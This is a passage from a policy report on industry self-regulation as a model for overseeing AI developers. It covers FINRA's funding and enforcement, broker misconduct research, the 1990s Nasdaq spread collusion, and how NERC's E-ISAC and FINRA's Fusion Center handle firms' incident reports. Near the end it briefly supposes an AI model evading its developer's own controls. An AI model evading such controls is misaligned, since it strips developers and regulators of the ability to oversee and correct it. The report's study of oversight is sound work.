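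FINRA similarly notes that its figures leave out the many investigations that end informally. In 2025 it expanded a program that lets firms fix possible systemic problems early. The program may well protect customers sooner than a two-year case would, but it also makes leniency harder to detect, because an outsider cannot tell a problem FINRA solved quietly from one it let go.

Large firms may be faring better than small ones. Lawyers at CSG Law calculated that formal actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020, while actions against large firms had fallen by about 32%. FINRA disputed the first figure, telling InvestmentNews (*Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*) that the increase was "far more modest". Even a modest increase would be notable if cases against large firms fell over the same period, because large firms pay most of the fees. But large firms also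 employ more compliance staff and may break fewer rules for their size, and case counts alone cannot show whether that explains the difference.

### Fees, fines and the board

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1,224 million in operating expenses and $1,623 million in operating revenue. About two thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's gross income, number of registered staff and trading volume. Another quarter comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams. Most of the rest comes from stock exchanges that hire FINRA to police their markets.

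FINRA's board approves its budget, whereas NERC's budget needs FERC's approval. In 2024 the board unanimously agreed to phase in higher fees between 2025 and 2029 (FINRA, 2024). Trading and industry income then grew faster than FINRA had expected. FINRA returned $50 million to member firms in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026.

During 2025 FINRA also cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, mainly through voluntary buyouts. It described the cuts as part of a reorganization to work more efficiently and use more technology. They were not due to a lack of money, since FINRA ended the year with a reserve of $2.3 billion, enough to cover more than a year and a half of planned spending. The reserve came originally from the sale of Nasdaq, and its size should let FINRA ignore complaints from the firms that fund it. Yet the board gave money back to those firms in the same year that it cut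 the staff who oversee them. A captured board might do this, but so might a nonprofit that has promised to break even. The effect on enforcement will take some years to show.

Fines create the opposite concern, that a regulator might punish firms to raise revenue. FINRA tries to prevent this by budgeting as if it will collect no fines and by ignoring fines when it sets pay. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of the money, which can go only to one-off projects, education and training, new legal requirements, or topping up low reserves.

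According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and spent $84.9 million on projects that fines could pay for. Reserves and surplus income covered the difference. The projects included $10.4 million for examiners' software, $9 million for helping members comply with the rules and $4.8 million for educating investors. Fines are not completely separate from the rest of FINRA's budget, because every extra dollar in fines would have saved a dollar of its other funds. Any incentive this creates is to impose larger fines, but FINRA has little need to act on it because it has $1.6 billion in other revenue.

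FINRA's by-laws require a majority of public governors, but FINRA could change that rule with the SEC's approval. The U.S. Code requires only fair representation of members and at least one director who represents investors and companies that issue securities and has no tie to a broker-dealer.

Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the public governors itself. This shields them from the members and the SEC, but it also lets the board pick successors who share its outlook. Small firms, which make up most of the membership, lost some voting power when the NASD adopted these arrangements in the 2007 merger. Each member firm received $35,000 as part of the deal.

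### Do bad brokers stay in business?

The best-known evidence on how the system treats misconduct comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public register, to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted an adviser as having a record of misconduct if, for example, a customer's complaint had led to a settlement or award, a regulator had imposed a penalty, or an employer had dismissed the adviser over an allegation.

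About 7% of advisers had such a record, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those dismissed were working in the industry again within a year. Some firms seemed to specialize in hiring advisers with records.

These numbers show that misconduct is often predictable and that much of the industry tolerates it. They are weaker evidence about FINRA, because firms may settle poor claims when settling costs less than a defence, and FINRA cannot bar someone merely because a customer complained. The study does not show how many of the repeat offenders FINRA could lawfully have removed. But FINRA runs the database that the economists used, so it could have seen the same pattern.

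Two of FINRA's own economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, had reported a similar pattern in 2015. The fifth of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than 55% of the investor harm cases in their sample.

FINRA's most direct response is its restricted-firm rule, which took effect in January 2022. Each year FINRA counts the complaints, penalties and similar events on the records of a firm and its brokers. If the firm exceeds the thresholds for its size, FINRA reviews it more closely and gives it one chance to reduce its staff. FINRA can then restrict the firm's business and make it set aside money that it cannot withdraw without permission. The rule uses the predictability that both studies found, and FINRA does not have to prove a new violation first. However, the thresholds identify firms that are unusual for their size, so a level of misconduct that is common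 among similar firms will not trigger the rule.

All of this depends on the accuracy of the records, and brokers can ask to have complaints removed. An arbitration panel in FINRA's forum decides whether to recommend removal, and a court must confirm it. In 2013 PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, studied removal requests in settled cases. It found that arbitrators granted about 90% of them between 2007 and early 2009, and about 97% from then until the end of 2011. PIABA is not a neutral source, since its members earn their living by suing brokers, but a high rate is plausible because a customer who has already been paid has little reason to oppose the request.

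A high success rate would be harmless if the deleted complaints were false, but many of them seem to have contained a useful warning. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied 6,660 requests for removal and found that brokers who had succeeded in removing a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Some of that gap may arise because brokers who deal with the public attract more complaints of every kind. The deletions would also make a study like Egan and colleagues' understate the problem.

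FINRA has since tightened the process. In 2014 it prohibited brokers from making a settlement conditional on the customer agreeing not to oppose removal. Since October 2023, a request that a broker files separately from the customer's case goes to three specially trained arbitrators with no ties to the industry. All three must agree to removal, and state regulators can take part in the hearing. These changes address the weakness PIABA identified, though the stricter panels came ten years after its study.

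### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from a firm that was a member of the NASD and then of FINRA. He had also sat on the NASD's board and chaired Nasdaq. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

FINRA argued that its authority covered Madoff's brokerage business, while the fraud took place in his investment advisory business. A special committee of FINRA's board reviewed the case in 2009 and partly accepted this argument, but it also concluded that examiners had come across facts they should have investigated further. The committee was more critical of FINRA's handling of a second Ponzi scheme, run by Allen Stanford. Several people had warned FINRA of a possible fraud years before Stanford's scheme collapsed.

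The SEC had no such gap in its authority but did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never conducted a competent investigation. Industry funding cannot explain that failure, because the SEC does not depend on the firms it regulates as FINRA does. The SEC's supervision of FINRA did not help either, because both examined Madoff's firm and neither checked with an independent party that the trades had taken place.

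After the Madoff fraud, FINRA opened an office for whistleblowers and another to detect fraud, so that serious tips would reach specialists quickly. The SEC required more advisers who control their clients' money to undergo surprise checks by independent accountants. Congress placed the auditors of broker-dealers under the national audit oversight board, because Madoff's auditor had been a tiny firm that nobody inspected. FINRA also sought authority over investment advisers, but Congress did not grant it, so an adviser without a brokerage business who ran a similar scheme today would still be outside FINRA's reach.

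## The Nasdaq price-fixing scandal: capture and its repair

Unlike Madoff, who hid his fraud from FINRA and the SEC, the dealers who kept trading costs high on the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s hid very little from the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. Members of an NASD committee described the practice at a meeting in 1990, but the NASD, which both owned and policed Nasdaq at the time, did not investigate.

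### What a quarter of a dollar costs

Nasdaq was a dealer market. Firms called market makers each posted a bid, at which they would buy a stock, and a higher ask, at which they would sell it. The gap between a firm's bid and ask is its dealer spread. Investors care more about the inside spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask across all dealers. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the inside spread on most stocks could be as narrow as 12.5 cents.

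Suppose the best bid for a stock is $20 and the best ask is $20.125. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $125. If the best ask is $20.25, the investor loses $250. The extra $125 is about 0.6% of the investment. Large institutions could often negotiate a better price, but small investors generally could not. According to the Justice Department (1996), about $2.4 trillion of stock changed hands on Nasdaq in 1995, so even small differences in the spread involved a lot of money.

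Dealers also had a reason to care about one another's prices, as the SEC explained in its 1996 report on the scandal. A dealer that received a customer's order usually filled the order itself at the best price on the screen, even if a competitor had posted that price. A dealer that narrowed the inside spread therefore won few extra orders but cut the profit of every other dealer in the stock.

### Seventy stocks without odd eighths

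In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), finance professors William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple and Lotus. They found that in 70 of them, dealers almost never posted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20.125 or $20.375. Without odd eighths, the inside spread on those stocks was at least 25 cents. Eisenbeiss (2002) reports that odd eighths were more common in the comparison group, 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American stock exchanges.

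Christie and Schultz inferred coordination by ruling out other explanations. They tested whether traders were using a coarser set of prices to simplify negotiation, along with trading activity and other factors that usually affect spreads, but none of these explained the missing odd eighths. When an odd-eighth quote appeared, it typically vanished within two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). The professors acknowledged that they had no conclusive proof of collusion, and an explanation they had not considered could still have been right.

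The dealers' reaction made an innocent explanation less likely. The newspaper reported the study on May 26, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that the next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple one trading day later. In Apple and Microsoft, virtually all the dealers switched together. The cost of dealing in a stock does not fall by half overnight, so a change in costs is unlikely to explain the narrower spreads.

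Publicity may not have been the only cause. On May 24, NASD officials had met dealers at the brokerage Bear Stearns, and an NASD executive had urged them to narrow their spreads. The change was also limited at first. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, cites four studies that found no similar reaction in the other stocks.

### An unwritten rule, enforced by telephone

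Investigators later found that a dealer whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart would quote only in quarters. Suppose one dealer quotes $20.00 and $20.75, a second quotes $20.25 and $21.00, and a third quotes $20.50 and $21.25. The best bid is $20.50 and the best ask is $20.75, so the inside spread is 25 cents. It cannot be narrower as long as every dealer quotes in quarters. To use odd eighths, a dealer first had to narrow its own spread, which made trading riskier for it. The SEC calculated that dealers followed this convention in more than 80% of the US stocks in Nasdaq's main tier before May 1994.

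Senior traders taught the convention to new ones as a matter of professional ethics. Dealers who broke it received angry phone calls, and others refused to trade with some of them. The Justice Department gave "You're spoiling it for everybody" as an example of what a caller might say.

The strongest evidence that the dealers did not need such wide spreads comes from Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. The same dealers traded the same stocks there anonymously and used odd and even eighths almost equally. About 85% of their Instinet quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. A narrow spread on Instinet did not reduce what dealers earned from the public, so they had little reason to punish one another for quoting one.

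Economists disagreed about how much the convention cost investors. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) studied 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for another exchange and found that spreads fell much more on those that had avoided odd eighths. Benston repeated the analysis with 1,044 stocks and attributed the difference to a few thinly traded ones with spreads of $1.50 or more. Neither author was entirely disinterested, since Barclay consulted for investors suing the dealers and the NASD had once hired Benston to review the original research.

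Others doubted that there was any effective collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that the missing odd eighths could result from preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not it is posting the best price. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, doubted that so many dealers could sustain collusion. The Instinet prices and the phone calls are hard to reconcile with a purely innocent explanation, but the total cost to investors remains uncertain.

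The NASD had a duty to investigate regardless of that total. Even Benston accepts that some dealers seem to have tried to fix prices, and that such attempts are illegal even if they fail.

### What the NASD knew

In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a Nasdaq-listed company, arguing that spreads were wider on Nasdaq than on the NYSE and urging the company to switch. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter in June 1990, with staff from the NASD's legal and market surveillance departments present. According to the SEC, one member said dealers had an "ethic" against narrowing spreads, and two others said anyone who tried would get phone calls asking why. The committee called this an "internal" matter and left it to a securities traders' association.

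In June 1992 a senior NASD executive sent the organization's top managers a memo containing much of what Christie and Schultz would publish two years later. The executive noted the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The managers did not open an investigation. *Forbes* reported the phone calls in August 1993, and the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." Later that year, large investors told the NASD in a survey that they suspected collusion, but it still did not investigate.

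When the academic study appeared, the NASD's chief operating officer told the Los Angeles Times that it was "slanderous". The NASD also sponsored economic research to discredit the study. Nasdaq's chief executive phoned a senior Vanderbilt professor to complain, and for a time Nasdaq stopped participating in the university's financial research centre, according to *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, from Vanderbilt's Owen School.

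The SEC traced much of this inaction to the NASD's two roles as Nasdaq's owner and its regulator. As owner, the NASD worried that wide spreads would drive companies to the New York Stock Exchange, so it treated the spreads as a commercial problem rather than a possible violation. Measured against an incident body's seven tasks, the NASD received the reports but misjudged their severity.

One of the NASD's attempts to narrow spreads may have made matters worse. The "excess spread" rule limited each dealer's spread to 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the stock. If a few dealers narrowed their spreads, the rule could force the others to follow, which gave the others another reason to stop them.

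### Whose interests the committees served

The NASD's by-laws guaranteed its member firms a majority on the board, and committees of members held much of the day-to-day power. The Trading Committee, which developed trading rules, consisted largely of market makers, and their representatives filled every seat on the subcommittee that studied spreads in 1992. Other committees decided whether the staff could bring a disciplinary case and then judged it, so dealers could help block the prosecution of other dealers.

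The NASD's enforcement priorities matched the dealers' interests. The NASD ran a system that automatically filled small orders at dealers' posted prices, and the dealers disliked the firms that used it most. The NASD listed a special phone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and conducted sweeps of heavy users. Its New York committee also delayed membership applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system actively. Some of these firms may well have broken rules, and the SEC did not judge individual cases.

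The NASD was much less strict about dealers who refused to trade at their own posted prices. Between 1991 and 1994 it brought six formal cases over such refusals against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought 13.

### The repair

In November 1994, after the government investigations had begun, the NASD's board appointed a committee under former US senator Warren Rudman to review the association's structure. In September 1995 the committee recommended putting the market and its regulation into separate subsidiaries, with more public members on their boards. The NASD filed a plan on April 10, 1996, and the SEC temporarily approved it the next day (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval*, 1996).

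On July 17 the Justice Department accused 24 large dealers of fixing prices and settled with them the same day. Its staff had taken more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded phone calls, according to the department's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996). The SEC censured the NASD in August. The dealers and the NASD settled without admitting wrongdoing.

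| Remedy | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Separation | One NASD subsidiary handles regulation and another runs the Nasdaq market |
| Public board members | Non-industry members hold a majority of seats on the NASD's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's |
| Enforcement spending | The NASD authorizes $25 million and commits another $75 million over five years, on top of its 1995 spending |
| Discipline | Members' committees lose their power to block cases, and legally trained officers preside over hearings |
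| Phone monitoring | Each of the 24 dealers records and reviews 3.5% of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week |
| Private settlement | Dealers pay investors roughly $1 billion |

The largest sum came from investors' lawsuits, because the Justice Department had no legal authority to recover damages. Benston puts the private settlement at $925 million, while a comment on Vanderbilt's Owen School page gives $1 billion. Either figure is more than nine times what the NASD promised to spend on enforcement.

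In January 1997, the SEC also began phasing in new rules of its own. They required dealers to display customers' orders that improved on the dealers' public prices. Dealers who offered better prices on systems such as Instinet had to make those prices available to the public. These rules weakened the convention directly, without relying on the NASD to catch dealers who followed it.

The old habits may have outlasted the first reforms. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) studied quotes under the new rules and found, as they had predicted, that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could post prices anonymously. This suggests that some dealers still feared retaliation.

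### Did supervision work?

Thomas, who proposes an SRO for AI, treats the scandal as a mistake that led to useful reform. There is a good case for that view. The SEC obtained the tapes, forced the NASD to change its governance, and made it pay for better surveillance. Before 1975, the SEC could do little to a failing self-regulator short of ending its registration, and it rarely acted. Congress gave it milder sanctions that year, and the SEC used them in this case. The reforms also lasted, since public governors still hold a majority on FINRA's board.

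The SEC did not detect the failure that it later repaired, although its 1963 study of the securities markets had already described dealers who refused to honour their prices and committees of members that set wide spreads. In 1994 the SEC temporarily approved limits on the small-order system, and it later cited the dealers' push for such limits as an example of their undue influence. In its report on the scandal, the SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing the misconduct.

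Nearly four years passed between the 1990 committee meeting and the press reports, and the government took another two to reach its settlements. A rival exchange, a magazine and two professors had all drawn attention to the problem before the SEC opened a formal inquiry in the fall of 1994. The Justice Department, which had no role in supervising the NASD, had begun its own investigation that summer. The professors could document the problem because dealers' quotes left a record that outsiders could study, whereas much of what happens inside an AI developer leaves no such record. Christie, one of the professors, is still amazed that nobody else had systematically examined the data.

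## Threat-sharing centers inside enforcement bodies: the E-ISAC and FINRA's Fusion Center

The NASD received reports of price-fixing and did not act on them. A self-regulator can also fail because companies never report problems to it. Suppose a utility finds an intruder in its control systems and, while tracing how the intruder got in, discovers that it had skipped a security check that NERC's standards require. Telling NERC would mostly benefit other utilities, by helping them block the same attack, but the utility that reported the intrusion could be fined.

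NERC and FINRA both fine firms, and each also runs a center within its organization where those firms can voluntarily report threats. NERC's center, the E-ISAC, has a written policy that keeps reports away from enforcement staff. FINRA's center, which opened in March 2026, relies on a less strict promise.

### The grid's exchange for threat reports

A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), and NERC has run the electricity industry's center, the E-ISAC, since 1999. NERC was still a voluntary council then, so the E-ISAC existed for years before NERC could fine anyone.

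The E-ISAC is a division of NERC, and its chief executive, Michael Ball, is also a NERC senior vice president. It has a few dozen employees, some of whom staff a 24-hour watch. The center and its network-monitoring program have accounted for roughly a third of NERC's budget in recent years. Utilities pay for most of the center's work outside that program through NERC's assessments, whether or not they use it.

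Companies that own or operate grid equipment in North America can join the E-ISAC without a separate fee. Ball (2025), in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, told a House subcommittee that the center had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, and that its members served over 85% of the continent's electricity meters. Its partners include government agencies, and 22 equipment makers and security firms take part through a vendor program. A committee of senior utility executives advises the center on strategy. This gives the industry considerable influence, but the center cannot write rules or excuse violations, so the industry has less to gain from capturing it than from capturing NERC's standards process.

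E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) asks members to report almost anything suspicious, including phishing emails, malware, unexplained login attempts, drones over substations and gunfire damage to equipment. Members can email, phone the watch team, or post on a secure website with or without their names. The guide encourages them to report early, even if they know little, because several vague reports may together reveal a pattern.

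The center's analysts add information from other sources and send the result back to members. They label each item with a Traffic Light Protocol color, which shows how widely recipients may share it. For urgent threats, the center issues bulletins to the whole industry and holds conference calls, often within hours. It can also use NERC's alerts, some of which require companies to reply.

### What the firewall covers

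Under NERC's firewall, a utility that phones the watch team about an intrusion speaks to staff who do no compliance work. A policy that NERC's trustees approved in 2013 forbids those staff to tell enforcement staff, directly or indirectly, about any possible violation they notice.

According to the E-ISAC guide, the center's code of conduct bars staff from disclosing confidential information in a company's report, or anything that would identify the company, without its explicit consent. Staff remove identifying details before sending a warning to a wider audience, so other utilities learn how the attack worked without learning which company was attacked.

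The firewall has several gaps:

- **The violation itself.** A utility gets no immunity by reporting to the center. NERC's auditors can still find the skipped security check in the utility's own records and penalize it.
- **Compulsory reports.** A voluntary report does not replace one that the law or a NERC standard requires, so a utility may have to describe the same intrusion to several agencies.
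- **FERC.** The policy binds NERC's staff, but FERC can also fine utilities. FERC's regulations require NERC to supply information that FERC needs to carry out the reliability law, and an internal NERC policy would not obviously defeat such a demand.
- **New rules.** Ball told Congress that general trends seen by the center can inform changes to the mandatory standards. This is a sensible use of the reports, but a utility may hesitate to supply evidence for a rule that will cost it money.

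Some protection comes from outside NERC, through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This federal law encourages companies to share threat information and limits how regulators can use what companies give the government. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and when Ball testified that December, Congress had extended it only to the end of January. A promise of confidentiality is less reliable when companies cannot tell whether the law behind it will exist in two months. Ball said the lapse would not immediately harm the center's work but asked Congress to renew the law.

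### Monitoring and rehearsal

The center's network-monitoring program, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), avoids part of the candour problem. Participating utilities install a device that collects data about their network traffic. Analysts at the Department of Energy's national laboratories compare the data with intelligence, some of it classified, about known attackers. If they find a match, the utility receives a warning, and the center passes a version that doesn't identify the utility to companies outside the program.

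The utility agrees to the monitoring in advance, so its staff don't have to recognize an attack or decide whether to report it. Agreeing in advance is easier because the utility does not yet have anything to hide. Participants keep ownership of their data and pay a fee. According to Ball, they supply more than 90% of US electricity customers.

Most of the companies outside CRISP are small. Since 2018, the Department of Energy has run a program to help small utilities join, with past funding of about $3 million a year. Some small utilities supply remote military sites, so a utility's size is a poor guide to its value as a target.

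CRISP's coverage is also limited. The E-ISAC guide describes it as monitoring companies' IT networks, which carry email and business software. An attacker who reaches the separate systems that control power equipment may leave little trace on the IT networks. A newer service, VISOR, searches public databases for members' computers that are visible from the internet and may be vulnerable, but it doesn't detect attackers who have already broken in.

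The center also runs GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, every two years. Utilities and government agencies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks, and senior executives discuss the decisions they would face. The eighth exercise took place in November 2025.

Exercises let companies reveal weaknesses without admitting to a real failure. After earlier exercises showed that companies might struggle to communicate in a major emergency, the center and its partners reviewed the industry's emergency procedures and made recommendations. Managers have less reason to hide a mistake in an exercise, since no customer lost power and no auditor will ask about it. But they know the exercise is coming, so it probably shows them at their best.

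### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that has broken into US infrastructure companies since mid-2021. It seems to be preparing for possible sabotage in a future conflict, so it tries to avoid detection. The hackers route their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers. They also rely on software already on a victim's computers, so ordinary antivirus tools, which look for malicious files, may find none.

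According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022. Microsoft and government agencies publicly identified the group in May 2023, and the E-ISAC then alerted the rest of the industry through its emergency bulletins and calls. The first warning came from monitoring and expert analysis, so it did not depend on a utility voluntarily reporting a break-in.

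Neither NERC nor the E-ISAC could remove the hackers. Utilities had to search their own networks, and in December 2023 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of the hijacked routers under a court order.

Early intelligence does little for a company that does not receive it or lacks the staff to act on it. In November 2023 the FBI phoned the small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to say that it appeared to have been hacked. Dragos, a security company working with the utility, found that Volt Typhoon had broken in around February, some four months after CRISP's first reports, and had been inside the network for more than 300 days.

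The SolarWinds attack of 2020 tested a different part of the system. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a network management software update from SolarWinds that thousands of organizations installed. The security company FireEye found the code while investigating a breach of its own systems and disclosed the attack on December 13.

NERC sent the industry an alert later that month, with recommended steps and questions companies had to answer. Manny Cancel, then the E-ISAC's chief executive, said the following April that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities sharing data with NERC had installed the compromised software. Each utility had to disconnect or repair its own copy. FireEye, Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy took over an internet address the malicious code depended on, which disabled the code on many machines.

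The alert gave NERC a picture of the whole industry that voluntary reports probably would not have provided. Its question was also easy for utilities to answer, because a utility that had installed a trusted supplier's update was, like hundreds of others, a victim of someone else's failure.

### A duty to report attacks

A NERC standard called CIP-008 also legally requires utilities to report some attacks. Until 2021, utilities had to report only incidents that had compromised or disrupted the systems that keep the grid running (FERC, 2018). They did not have to report an intruder who had entered their network and prepared an attack but had not yet interfered with those systems.

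Utilities reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016. Yet in 2016 the Department of Energy, which has its own reporting form, received four reports of actual or suspected cyberattacks on the electricity system. The federal response team for industrial control systems handled 59 incidents in the wider energy sector, which includes oil and gas. NERC acknowledged that mandatory reports did not accurately reflect the risk.

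In January 2017 the Foundation for Resilient Societies, a nonprofit that campaigns for grid security, asked FERC to require better detection, reporting and removal of malware. FERC declined to order new rules on detection and removal but took up the reporting problem. NERC and utility trade groups agreed that more data would be useful and wanted NERC to collect it through a formal data request, but FERC insisted on a stricter standard.

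In July 2018, Order No. 848 required NERC to extend the reporting duty to attempted attacks. The order also covered attacks on the electronic boundary around important grid computers and on the systems that control access through it. According to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025), each report must describe the effect that the attacker achieved or sought, the method of attack, and how far the intrusion got. Utilities must report to the E-ISAC and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and NERC must publish an anonymized summary every year.

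The revised standard, CIP-008-6, took effect on January 1, 2021. It covers systems that NERC ranks as medium or high impact, which leaves out most of the grid's computers. A utility must report an actual compromise or disruption within one hour of determining that it occurred. It must report an attempt by the end of the next day, and send an update within seven days of learning something new.

The wider duty has produced very few reports. Utilities filed two in 2021, eight in 2022, three each in 2023 and 2024, and one in 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). All sixteen reports from the first four years described attempts, and none met the standard's definition of an actual compromise.

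The three reports from 2024 show what utilities consider worth reporting. One utility received 20 warnings of failed logins from internet addresses in Wyoming and Florida, all using the same username. Another had two waves of password guessing about a month apart, and the second locked roughly 20 staff out of their accounts. The third noticed a foreign computer scanning the network that controls its equipment, and its firewall blocked the scan. The utilities' defences worked in all three cases, so the incidents gave them little reason for embarrassment.

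The low numbers may partly reflect good security. Ball testified that no cyberattack was known to have cut off power to customers in North America. Utilities might also be sharing some attempts voluntarily without classifying them as reportable. But the standard has an obvious weakness because each utility sets its own criteria for what counts as an attempt (Daily Energy Insider, *FERC expands reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents*).

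Some discretion over what counts as an attempt is unavoidable, because computers connected to the internet face failed logins and scans all day. But a utility that defines attempts broadly has more work to do and more deadlines to meet, and missing one is a violation. The people who write the criteria therefore have a reason to keep them narrow, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

NERC reviewed the standard in 2021 and 2022 and decided that it needed a minimum threshold for reporting attempts. It appointed a drafting team in July 2023. In March 2025, almost seven years after FERC ordered utilities to report attempts, the team was still at work and NERC had not settled on a definition of an attempt.

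### FINRA's Fusion Center

FINRA opened its Financial Intelligence Fusion Center at the end of March 2026, after a pilot with firms of different sizes. The center collects reports of cyberattacks and fraud, adds information from FINRA and agencies such as the FBI, and sends warnings to brokers. Before the launch, FINRA reported that it had sent more than 6,000 notices through the third quarter of 2025 warning firms about weaknesses in software and services they bought from others.

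Enrollment is voluntary and carries no extra fee. By August, when the service was less than five months old, more than 1,000 firms had enrolled, nearly a third of the membership, according to FINRA's *FIFC Reaches 1,000 Users* (2026). But a firm can enroll just to read the warnings, so the number is better evidence of demand for intelligence than of willingness to supply it.

The center wants technical details, such as the addresses and methods attackers use, but a firm can submit as little as it likes. In a podcast FINRA (2026) released in August, David Ring, its senior director for strategic and threat intelligence, said firms had complained that their reports to government agencies often disappeared into a "black hole". A member of Ring's team therefore answers every submission personally.

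According to Ring, three firms sent in phishing emails on the first day, and the center's analysts realized that they were all versions of the same message. Within two hours, the analysts had issued an alert with details that other firms could use to block it. Another time, a firm submitted extensive research on a network of scammers. FINRA's specialists found parts of the network that the firm had missed, and the two teams met to compare findings.

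The center also warns firms about problems they have not noticed. It told one small firm that someone appeared to be scanning its public systems for weaknesses. The firm blocked the activity, searched its network and found no sign of a break-in. Small firms may gain most from these warnings, since many cannot afford their own security teams.

FINRA protects reporting firms less than NERC does in one important respect. In the center's public guide, *Financial Intelligence Fusion Center (FIFC)*, FINRA promises not to publish what firms submit or reveal the source to other firms, but the guide contains no rule that keeps submissions from FINRA's examiners. These promises protect a firm from competitors and the press, but a firm deciding whether to admit a mistake may worry more about its regulator.

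Ring addressed this worry on the podcast, saying that the center did not ask for information in order to start examinations or share it within FINRA for regulatory action, and that there were "zero examples" of FINRA using a submission against the firm that made it. This offers some reassurance, but the center had been open for only four months, and the promise concerns the purpose of sharing. It does not clearly bar an examiner from seeing a submission that a specialist elsewhere in FINRA has received for another reason, and the examiner could not easily forget it, even if nobody meant to start a case.

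| | E-ISAC | Fusion Center |
|---|---|---|
| Host | NERC | FINRA |
| Opened | 1999 | March 2026 |
| Can members choose whether to share? | Yes, apart from compulsory reports | Yes |
| Can they post without giving their name? | Yes | Not yet; FINRA is considering it |
| Are identities removed from warnings? | Yes, unless the member consents | Yes |
| What keeps reports from enforcement staff? | A written policy and a code of conduct | An assurance from the center's staff |

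Firms must still make any report that the securities rules require. FINRA's Rule 4530, for example, gives a firm 30 days to report a significant or widespread violation after concluding that one occurred. A firm that discovers its own mistake caused a data breach may therefore have to tell FINRA anyway. The public guide directs questions about these duties to the firm's risk monitoring team, the FINRA staff who oversee it. A cautious lawyer might advise the firm to work out what it must tell those staff before it sends anything to the Fusion Center.

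### Do firms report their own failures?

The evidence suggests that firms will readily report outside attacks to a center inside their regulator. All the examples from FINRA's podcast involve such attacks. A firm that forwards a phishing email admits no fault and may even look vigilant. FINRA also chose the examples and the enthusiastic members who opened the podcast, so they show the center at its best.

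There is much less evidence that firms volunteer their own mistakes. The E-ISAC's firewall is more than a decade old and utilities seem to value the center, but that doesn't prove they are candid with it. The compulsory reports don't prove it either. There was only one in 2025, which could mean that the grid was safe, that utilities defined attempts narrowly, or that they kept quiet.

A better test would compare what firms report with what someone else finds. FERC did this roughly in 2018, when it compared the missing CIP-008 reports with the federal response team's 59 cases, and the result suggested that utilities were underreporting. NERC could make a more precise comparison with CRISP by counting how many of the intrusions it detects the utilities had already noticed, and how many of those they had reported to the center. NERC could release these figures without naming anyone.

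Utilities do admit failures to NERC's enforcement staff. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reported more than 800 violations of just five security standards in 2025. In the past, companies have found and reported most violations of NERC's standards themselves. They have good reason to, since NERC treats minor violations leniently if a company reports and fixes them, and an auditor may discover them anyway.

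This complicates the argument for the firewall. Many of the 800 violations were probably small lapses, such as late paperwork, which are easier to admit than a serious break-in. But the comparison suggests that distance from the enforcer is only one influence on candour. A company may also speak up because it expects lenient treatment or expects the regulator to find out. Both incentives are weaker for incident reports, since an auditor can more easily spot a missing record than an intrusion that nobody wrote down.

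A frontier AI developer can report an outside attack, such as a criminal's attempt to steal a model, much as a broker reports a phishing email. But when a model evades its developer's own controls, the report describes a failure of the product and perhaps of the people who tested it. The grid and securities centers have published little about their experience with reports of such internal failures.

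### Should the center leave NERC?

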